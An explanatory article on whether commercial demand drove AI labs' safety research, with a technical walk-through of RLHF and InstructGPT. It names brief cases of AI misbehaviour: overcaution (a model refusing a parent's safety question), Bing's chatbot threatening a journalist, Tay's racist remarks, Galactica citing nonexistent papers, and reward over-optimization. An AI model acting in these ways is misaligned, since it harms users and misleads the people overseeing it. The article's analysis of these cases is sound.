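# Commercial demand for alignment techniques as a driver of AI safety research

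## What is being explained, and the terms used

Commercial demand for alignment techniques is one proposed reason why artificial intelligence (AI) companies began to fund research on making AI safe. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. On this account, methods devised for alignment also turned language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into products people would pay for, and companies funded safety teams mainly for that reason. Rival accounts put more weight on the beliefs of founders, staff and donors, or on outside pressure.

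All of these accounts try to explain the growth in AI safety staff at companies. Around 2015 only a handful of people did this work inside companies. OpenAI had roughly 50 or 60 employees in total in 2018, according to courtroom testimony in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, so its safety staff cannot have been large. By May 2026 about 200 people worked on safety there, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a report on testimony by OpenAI board member Zico Kolter. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Olson thought this alarmingly few compared with what the same companies spend on making their models more powerful. An explanation of the growth therefore also has to be consistent with how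 small the safety share has stayed.

### Frontier labs and their money

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. There are few of them, partly because of the cost. The research group Epoch AI refers to a handful of companies and research labs in *Leading AI companies*. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) focuses on companies whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train, and treats Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as arguably the leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies on safety, covers a longer list of nine, including Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and three Chinese developers.

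The early labs were funded by donations or by a parent company. DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Its founders then decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract top talent and raise large sums. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in 2026 that this was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was defending himself against Musk's accusation that he had stolen a charity, so he had a strong incentive to describe the change as unavoidable.

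The later sums make his account plausible. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, raised $65 billion in one funding round in 2026, about 1,700 times Musk's gift. By then its annualized sales (recent sales scaled up to a full year) exceeded $47 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted draft papers for selling shares to the public. Philanthropy is still a source of funding. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit arm, now the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience". But the foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in the company, so this money also depends on commercial success.

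Safety researchers at a frontier lab draw salaries and use the same scarce chips that the lab needs to train its next model and serve customers. Whoever approves their budget has to compare their work with other uses of those people and chips. Academics also have to persuade someone to fund them, usually a grant committee, but the committee has no product to ship.

The person who gives approval can change. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The arrangement could help safety staff because it brings them closer to the people who build the models. It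 could also leave them competing for resources inside a department that mainly works to make models more capable.

Mission statements are a poor guide to these decisions. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. The company still had its roughly 200 safety staff the following spring.

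### Alignment, safety research, post-training and alignment tax

An AI assistant is *misaligned* if it follows the words of a request but misses what the user meant. Asked to free up space on a laptop, for example, it might delete the family photographs because they are the largest files. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment broadly, as any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". Developers and users may also intend different things. A shop can set up a chatbot to discuss only its own goods while a customer wants a comparison with a rival's. Part of *alignment* work is training models to handle such conflicts.

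*Safety research* is technical work meant to prevent accidents or misuse of AI. It includes alignment but is broader. For example, if a chatbot writes a fraudster a convincing message that looks as if it came from a bank, it has done what its user intended, so better obedience to users would not help. Research on detecting and blocking such requests is still safety research. Delaney and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They use "safe AI development" to mean building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident, while alignment generally means getting a system to act as its developer intends.

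Companies use the word "safety" more loosely than this. OpenAI's *Safety* news page has covered both a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers. Kolter described OpenAI's safety groups as including the people who write the specification for how its models should behave, as well as teams that carry out investigations. Anthropic lists separate research teams for alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally), stress-testing models, and studying their effects on society. Any count of safety staff depends on which of these groups are included.

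*Post-training* is all the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. If asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, a model that has only learned to predict text may continue with three more questions about carpets, as a page of household queries might. After post-training, it answers the question. Much of the change comes from preference training, in which developers tune the model on judgements of which output is better. The best-known variety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people make the comparisons. Post-training also includes work that has little to do with safety, such as training models to write code, so a large post-training department does not necessarily do much safety work.

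*Alignment tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a model aligned. For example, a chatbot trained to withhold recipes for poison may perform worse because it also refuses to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A month of extra testing before a launch adds lost time and lost sales to the tax. The tax can also be negative, for instance if teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful. A company has a financial reason to pay for alignment when the tax is negative, but when it is positive the company needs some other reason, such as fear of a scandal, a legal duty or a belief that the danger is real.

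### Where safety work and product work overlap

Language models sometimes make up facts and state them with confidence. A nurse might ask a chatbot for the highest safe dose of a medicine for a small child, and the model, having no reliable figure, might invent one. A researcher who trains the model to admit that it does not know removes one way a child could be harmed. This training also makes the model easier to sell to hospitals, which gain little from a system if their staff must check every answer. Nobody could tell from the finished model whether the company paid for the work to prevent harm or to increase sales.

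OpenAI counts this kind of work as safety. Its description of its defences starts with training, which includes making models "reliable even in the face of uncertainty". A sales team could accurately present the same improvement as a product feature. OpenAI has also said that it wants to learn how to optimize safety and capability (what a model is able to do) under a single objective. If it succeeded, the two would be even harder to separate. Delaney and colleagues already see no clear boundary between safety research and capability research.

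Fortune (2024) reported that some of the most effective ways of stopping current models from using racist language or writing malware came from researchers concerned with artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their methods can be classed as safety research, based on what the researchers were worried about, or as product development, based on how the methods were used. This makes it risky to infer a company's motive from the name of a team or the title of a paper.

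Counts of published papers may also miss some of the research with the strongest commercial motive. Research that makes a system both safer and more capable is useful to competitors, and Delaney and colleagues give this as one reason a company might keep it private.

Plenty of safety work clearly does not make a model more useful to ordinary customers. For example, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon does nothing for a customer who wants a letter drafted, so a company that pays for this test must have a reason other than giving customers better answers.

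### Three ways safety research can pay a company

Delaney and colleagues set out three incentives that might lead a purely self-interested company to do safety research: usefulness, reputation and regulation. They deliberately left out the values of leaders and employees. They accepted that a wish to reduce large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, but they could not see how such values would affect the choice between research projects, and they thought the companies might become more profit-driven as the stakes rose.

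Usefulness is the most direct of the three. Safety research sometimes yields a better product, which customers pay for. Delaney and colleagues' example is RLHF, which began as a safety technique and also made models more likely to respond helpfully. A manager can see this kind of return within months, in sales or in how many users come back.

A reputation for care should help a company win customers and recruits, and it leaves the company with less to fear from an incident that puts its name in the news. Lazzaro (2024) offers tentative evidence of the effect on hiring, reporting that growing distrust of Altman might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Published research can earn a company a good reputation, but reassuring statements cost less, so the company will be tempted to try those first. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI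 and xAI, the leaders' reassuring public statements diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

Regulation gives companies a reason to do research that helps them comply with current and expected rules. Many jurisdictions have considered requiring that AI decisions be explainable in important settings. Techniques for explaining a model's decisions would help a company meet such a rule, and might also help engineers prevent accidents. Companies have produced more safety documents as rules have approached. By late 2025, at least 12 had a frontier safety framework, a document describing how they intend to test their models and reduce risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put this at more than double the number a year earlier. As American and European deadlines came closer in 2026, five of the leading companies published or updated fuller versions,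 but the Future of Life Institute found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Companies may also spend their compliance budgets on lawyers and routine testing rather than research.

Governments can suspend a company's product as well as fine the company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Such an order cuts off sales of a flagship product, which gives a company a strong interest in satisfying officials before a launch. It is much less clear whether more safety research would have prevented this order.

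One piece of work can benefit a company in several of these ways. RLHF made chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult users, so it served both usefulness and reputation. A budget line for RLHF does not show which of the two persuaded the person who approved it.

### Timeline

- 2014: Google buys the London AI lab DeepMind.
- 2015: OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit.
- 2017: Paul Christiano, who contributed foundational work on RLHF, begins to lead alignment research at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.
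- 2021: Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI the year before partly over its commercial priorities, founds Anthropic with former colleagues, as Fortune (2025) recounts.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2023: AI companies begin to publish voluntary protocols for severe risks, by the dating in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to publish such protocols at the AI Seoul Summit.
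- June 2026: Anthropic submits a confidential draft filing for a sale of shares to the public.
- July 2026: OpenAI puts its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety.

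## Three accounts of why labs paid for safety research

### Product demand

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, after six months of what it called safety research, risk assessment and iteration. *If your AI model is going to sell* (Belfield 2023), an article on the news site Vox, argued that the release showed how safety gives a company a competitive advantage. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the earlier model to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disclosed that OpenAI had acknowledged him in GPT-4's safety documentation.

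Belfield argued that "you can't make money if you've had to take your language model down". His best evidence is a list of failed products. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had made racist remarks. In November 2022 Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it had cited academic papers that did not exist. ChatGPT came out the same month and grew to more than 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it down.

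One of Belfield's cases fits his account less well. Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on GPT-4, and in early 2023 the chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, stopped the chatbot from answering questions about itself, and kept it running. At about the same time, it laid off its AI ethics and society team. A company can sometimes repair an embarrassing product cheaply, without new research. Much of what Belfield recommended was also routine, such as removing toxic text from the training data, monitoring customers' use and employing moderators. Only the training step, with RLHF and an automated check against written rules, drew heavily on alignment research.

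Aschenbrenner made a more ambitious argument the same month in *Want to win the AGI race?*. He told readers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence before China did that the "binding constraint" on deploying it could well be their ability to align it. A lab might own the most capable system in the world and be unable to release it. Customers play a small part in this argument, although he doubted that anyone could deploy a future model across the economy without being sure it would obey the law. He expected most of the pressure to come from newspapers, employees, boards and governments. He compared a lab with a drug company asking the American regulator to approve a medicine that might kill everyone. He thought society would react clumsily, as he believed it had to covid, but that an over-cautious public would demand even stronger proof of safety. Even if that demand blocked release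 in only half of the plausible futures, a convincing solution would be worth a great deal of money.

Belfield and Aschenbrenner were both advising companies on what they would gain by spending more on safety. Aschenbrenner also complained that nobody was doing the work well enough, a complaint he would have had less reason to make if the commercial case had already persuaded the labs. The two articles establish that a commercial motive existed by early 2023, but they are weak evidence that labs had built their safety teams for that reason.

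Sales staff and customers offer better evidence that the motive later took hold. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model, Claude, was more secure than competing models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "synergies" between safety work and what businesses want. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quoted his sister Daniela, the company's president, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Still, Kahn attributed Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks such as coding. When Kate Jensen, who had run sales at Anthropic, explained why customers trusted Claude, she talked about whether it did what they asked, which is a kind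 of alignment but also something customers would want from any software.

Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, accepted much of this account and treated it as a criticism. In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), she wrote that a "financial sidequest" had complicated the labs' stated mission, and that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". She pointed out that RLHF resembles the focus groups companies have long used to design products. The values Anthropic trained into Claude, "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty", were also its biggest selling point. Dai thought such training taught a chatbot to sound good without changing much underneath. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they described a Mei Ling and a Mei Chen, both shy, studious and diligent.

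Dai thought most people at OpenAI were sincere, but that an organisation's objectives differ from those of its members. Her case rests on how well the main directions of alignment research happened to suit building better products. However, she considered only research on shaping how models behave, where one would expect the most overlap with product development, and left out most research on how models work internally, which is harder to sell.

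### Conviction

Dario Amodei answered a similar charge in 2025, when Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei replied, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that he and his future cofounders were at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, measuring how language models improved with more data and computation. Training a model then cost $1,000 or $10,000. They forecast that the improvement would continue up to models costing billions, with serious consequences for the economy and national security, and they left because they did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking the dangers seriously enough. By his account, they became worried because of this forecast, before there was much of a market.

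Amodei gave several examples of Anthropic acting on that worry at its own expense. From early on, it funded a team in mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. He said this research had "no commercial value" for about the first four years, and that Anthropic published all of it. The company also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Anthropic was the first lab to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stricter precautions as its models become more dangerous, and its rivals followed within months.

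The interpretability team is the most persuasive of these examples because it required salaries and computing power every year. It could also have attracted recruits and improved the company's reputation, but a company that wanted only those benefits could have got them for less money. The delay looks like a large sacrifice now, but nobody at Anthropic could have known how popular ChatGPT would be, so it is hard to say how much the founders thought they were giving up. The scaling policy is weaker evidence, because if competitors with different founders copied it within months, they cannot have seen it as much of a sacrifice.

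OpenAI's *GPT-4* documentation quotes the company's Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This promise is hard to explain as a way to increase sales, because no customer would pay extra for it. But it requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival has roughly an even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI left the details to be worked out case by case.

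Conviction can also create a commercial motive. According to Dai, Anthropic builds powerful models because it needs to study the most capable ones to understand their risks. Those models are expensive, so a founder who holds this view has a safety reason to seek revenue, and may sincerely fear the technology while asking the safety team for something that will sell.

### Reputation, recruitment and expected rules

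A manager who doubts that AI is dangerous and sees no product use for safety research might still fund a team to improve the company's reputation, help it recruit or prepare for expected rules. Delaney and colleagues include all three among the incentives described earlier, but do not argue that these outweigh usefulness. They cite surveys in which majorities were concerned about AI and supported safety efforts. They also suggest that some kinds of research interest the public more than others, so a company concerned with its reputation would have reason to favour topics it can explain easily.

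Recruitment connects this account with the one based on conviction. If researchers are scarce and believe AI is dangerous, a lab that wants to hire them has to offer them safety work, whatever its directors think. The researchers' beliefs then affect the budget just as a demand for higher pay would.

The timing of publications might reveal a concern for reputation. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, suggests that a lab might hold back an important safety result until the public cared more about safety, because publishing it then would do more for the lab's image. On his blog, Willison (2023) quoted a harsher view from Lucas Ropek, who thought the industry had embraced safety largely to reassure people about unsettling technology, and that the effort would count for nothing once it conflicted with making money.

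According to Kahn, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it exaggerated threats to win support for rules it was best placed to follow. If this was a strategy, it was going badly in 2025. The administration wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Amodei was absent from a White House dinner for the leaders of top technology companies. These setbacks do not clear Anthropic of the charge, since the strategy may simply have failed, but they make simple self-interest a less plausible explanation.

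The reputation account is hard to refute because almost any spending can be explained as reputation-building after the fact. It is testable only if it makes specific predictions about when spending rises. If the account is right, safety budgets should rise after scandals, during competition for talented staff and before new laws, more than they rise with sales.

### Did demand create the teams, enlarge them or choose their topics?

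People who say that commerce drove safety research may mean that it created the teams, enlarged them, or determined what they worked on. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. At Anthropic, for example, it is hard to see how customer demand could have created the safety programme, since Amodei told Kahn that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money".

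Revenue from customers could easily have enlarged the safety team later. Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, while its annualized sales approached $10 billion. Many of the new staff were salespeople, support engineers and marketers, so the total is a poor guide to the number of safety researchers. If a company keeps a fixed share of its staff on safety and sales let it grow tenfold, customers have paid for a much larger safety team even though nobody decided that safety sells. The product-demand explanation also requires that managers expanded the team because they expected its work to improve the product.

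Dai's criticism is about the choice of topics, and it could be right even if people founded every safety team out of conviction. Researchers might have started many projects for safety reasons, and the company might then have given more people and chips to those that improved the product, without managers ordering commercially useful research. RLHF could have begun as a sincere safety project and still have become prominent later because it improved the product.

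### What economists know about demand and invention

Economists have argued for decades about whether inventions follow markets or scientific discoveries. Demand-pull is the theory that they follow markets. Its most influential advocate was Jacob Schmookler, who titled a chapter of his 1966 book "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) sets out Schmookler's reasoning that the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit. In his account, a larger market makes an invention more profitable and brings more inventive people into contact with the problem.

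Schmookler counted patents on machinery and other capital goods according to the industry that would use them. Across up to 23 industries, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents, and an industry with twice the investment had about twice the patents. When he counted patents by the industry that produced them, sales accounted for only about 43% of the variation. He argued that this figure was lower because companies in fields such as chemicals and electronics had more science to draw on and so invented more for each dollar of sales.

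Scherer repeated the exercise with 15,112 patents from 443 large American corporations, analysing the 8,875 that his team could trace to between one and three industries of use. For capital goods, which Schmookler had studied, investment accounted for about 54% of the variation across 245 industries. For industrial materials, comparable measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20%. Demand mattered in both cases, but Schmookler had happened to study the kind of invention that best fit his theory.

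Mowery and Rosenberg's *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979) had already criticized the wider literature. It found that most of the studies they reviewed defined "demand factors" too broadly, including influences that belonged elsewhere. According to a summary of the article, some studies also selected cases by outcome, left out basic research, or measured the spread of inventions instead of their creation. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient.

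Their objection applies to AI safety. If "demand" includes customers, newspapers, regulators, and worried boards and employees, no history of the safety teams could contradict the claim that demand produced them. It is more useful to define demand narrowly, as customers buying more or paying more because a safety method has improved the model. Under that definition, most of Aschenbrenner's argument falls under reputation and regulation, even though he was writing about commercial value.

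Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, a 2004 article on the drug industry, used a stricter definition and a simple model. Suppose that a dollar of research produces δ new drugs on average, so that one new drug costs 1/δ dollars. The company with the best drug earns a profit of mY a year, where Y is the total income of the patients who need that type of drug and m is the profit on each dollar of it. It loses this position when a rival finds something better, which happens at the rate n at which new drugs appear. With an interest rate of r, the position is worth mY/(r + n). Companies keep adding research until this value has fallen to the cost of a new drug. Setting the two equal gives

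n = δmY − r

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The size of the market and the ease of the science multiply each other, so a vast market produces nothing if researchers have no promising idea. In a very small market, profit-seeking companies do no research at all.

This is difficult to test because good products create their own markets. Acemoglu and Linn got round the problem by using the ageing of the baby boom generation, which changed the number of likely users of each type of drug for reasons unconnected with science. They held drug use at each age constant, calculated how the potential market changed with population and income, and compared those changes with American drug approvals. A 1% larger potential market led to 4% more new non-generic drugs. Since a 1% rise in their measure of the potential market also went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, new drugs grew roughly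 in proportion to sales.

Later estimates vary. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, found that a 1% larger market brought only about 0.25% more new drugs. *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, examined how markets affect the biomedical research that comes before drug development. It used the sudden change in market size caused by Medicare Part D, the American programme that began covering older people's prescriptions in 2006, and found no causal effect on research over the following decade. Together, the studies suggest that market size affects products more than the science behind them. If AI is similar, customers should have had more effect on the refinement of RLHF than on mechanistic interpretability.

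There is also good evidence that prices can redirect research within an industry. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold at the American retailer Sears, which became much cheaper but hardly more energy-efficient between 1960 and 1980. Over the next decade, after energy prices had risen, the air conditioners became much more efficient while their costs barely changed. The same kind of shift could have happened inside existing safety teams.

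This work is hard to apply to the labs for two reasons. First, preference training helped create the market for chatbots, so safety hiring and sales could have risen together after 2022 whichever caused the other. AI has had no equivalent of the baby boom, which changed demand for drugs independently of research. Second, companies can anticipate demand. Acemoglu and Linn concluded that drug research responds to markets expected 10 to 20 years ahead, so a safety team older than its company's first product does not by itself refute demand-pull. However, drug companies could forecast their markets from population data, and AI labs had no comparable guide to future demand.

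### What each account predicts

All three accounts predict more safety staff after ChatGPT, so growth alone does not show which is right. Their predictions differ more on when teams began, which teams survived, and what happened at companies whose founders were not especially worried about AI. The table uses the narrow definition of demand.

| Evidence | Product demand | Conviction | Reputation, recruitment and regulation |
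|---|---|---|---|
| Founding dates | Teams begin when the company has a product or a realistic plan for one | Teams begin with the company, or when worried researchers join, even with no product in sight | Teams begin when the press, recruits or lawmakers start asking about safety |
| Hiring after 2022 | Safety hiring follows sales, mostly in work that improves the model for customers | Hiring follows the perceived danger of new models and includes teams that earn nothing | Hiring jumps after scandals and before new rules, with many posts in testing and documentation |
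| Programmes closed | Work with no product use goes first, especially when chips are scarce | Unprofitable work survives while its believers hold power and closes when they leave | Obscure work goes first; work that outsiders know about or regulators request survives |
| Firms without a safety-minded founding group | They build similar teams once they sell similar products | They do little beyond what the product needs | They do what their own governments, press and recruits expect |
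| Research topics | Following instructions, accuracy and blocking embarrassing outputs | Dangers from future models, such as deception, whether or not customers care | Topics that are easy to explain to the public or that help with compliance |

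## How human feedback made language models usable

If customer demand paid for safety research, at least one safety method must have made a product noticeably easier to sell. The best-documented candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's alignment team used to turn GPT-3, a 2020 language model, into the InstructGPT models. OpenAI made these the default models on its paid service ten months before it released ChatGPT, and announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

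### Why GPT-3 was awkward to sell

The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Customers used it through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send text to the model and get text back. Fortune (2022) called the API OpenAI's "sole commercial product".

GPT-3 had learned only to predict text from the internet, so it continued whatever a customer typed. In one example OpenAI published, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 replied with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT's answer began, "People went to the moon".

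Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform".

Experienced customers got round this by disguising a request as the start of a document. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives invented examples modelled on real use. A GPT-3 customer who wanted a simple summary might write that a second grader had asked what a passage meant, paste in the passage, and add "I rephrased it for him in plain terms", so that the model would continue with the summary. An InstructGPT customer could just ask for a summary for a second-grade student.

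Writing a prompt that got GPT-3 to follow requests took skill. Two of the researchers held a contest in which each spent an hour with GPT-3, looking for the best all-purpose opening to put before customers' requests. Diogo Almeida won, and the team used his opening to give GPT-3 a better chance in comparisons with InstructGPT. Programmers might put up with a product that needed this kind of prompting, but it would be hard to sell to anyone who expected to type a question and get an answer.

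### Demonstrations, rankings and the reward model

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, chosen partly for their ability to spot offensive or sensitive text. The labellers first wrote demonstrations, or examples of good answers to prompts. They also had to write most of the about 13,000 training prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learned to predict the next word, but from examples in which a useful answer followed every request.

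Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. A higher score means the labellers would probably like the answer more.

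The formula that turns comparisons into scores comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the derivation. Suppose that two answers have strengths p₁ and p₂, both positive, and that a judge prefers the first with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r allows the score r to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r₁ then gives

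P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices the labellers actually made come out as probable as possible. For a prompt x with K ranked answers, Ouyang and colleagues minimized

loss = −[2 / K(K − 1)] × Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

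averaged over all prompts. The sum runs over every pair of answers to the prompt, y⁺ is the answer that the labeller ranked higher, y⁻ is the one ranked lower, and K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs.

For example, a labeller might compare two answers to the moon landing prompt, a short explanation and a list of further questions, and prefer the explanation. If the reward model scores the explanation 2.0 and the list 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns a probability of 82% to the labeller's choice. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 18% and the loss would rise to about 1.70. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the difference in scores in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the answer the labeller rejected, so the adjustment is about four and a half times as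 strong when the scores are swapped.

Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself. Before the next step, the researchers shifted all the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the same answer came up as many as eight times, which made the reward model overfit (fit its training examples too closely to judge new ones well). Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this.

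### Reinforcement learning

The last step needed no new work from the labellers. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model about 31,000 prompts from customers. The model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training went through 256,000 rounds of this. The quantity to maximize was

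average[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average[ log π(t) ]

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's answers y. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is that probability before reinforcement learning started. The second average is over passages t from the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-3.

The term with β is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers set β to only 0.02, but the penalty builds up over a long answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model has become 1.5 times as likely to produce each of them. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 40.5 and the penalty about 0.81, more than half the gap between the two scores in the moon landing example.

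A penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement. Training that maximizes its scores without limit tends to produce answers that score well but that people dislike, which Lambert calls over-optimization. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, β, labellers gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value.

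The term with γ, which is set to 27.8, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it after finding that reinforcement learning had damaged some of GPT-3's other abilities.

### What the labellers preferred

The team tested the models on prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 prompted with the contest-winning opening 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

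Ouyang and colleagues checked their results for two possible biases. Their test prompts came from people who were already using an early InstructGPT and so wrote in a style that suited it, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. The labellers had also supplied the training data, so they might have been rewarding their own tastes. A separate group of labellers who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

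Neither check involved asking customers. The labellers had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted, and any two of them agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time. The prompts also came from a web page where customers could try out the models, not from finished products. The study shows that hired judges thought the answers were much better, which is good but indirect evidence that the product had become easier to sell.

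Some of InstructGPT's improvements over GPT-3 were ones a business would pay for. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also better at following explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, and labellers more often judged its answers suitable for a customer assistant.

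The customers' prompts seem to have been valuable in themselves. The team also trained GPT-3 on two large academic collections of tasks with instructions, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying text and answering factual questions. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A company could see this from its paying users' requests, which university groups mostly lacked.

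Improvements in safety were smaller. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without the instruction the advantage disappeared. When the researchers asked for maximally biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic, with an average score on an automatic measure of 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on the two tests they used. They thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually did what the user asked, even if that could cause harm.

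That limitation follows from how the researchers ran the training. While collecting the training data, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". They explained that training a model to refuse some requests involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The version of RLHF that first reached customers mostly taught the model to be useful, which would also have been the commercial priority.

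### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse at several standard academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and added the γ term to try to reduce it. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher scores are better, and each test has its own scale.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With original training text mixed in |
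|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

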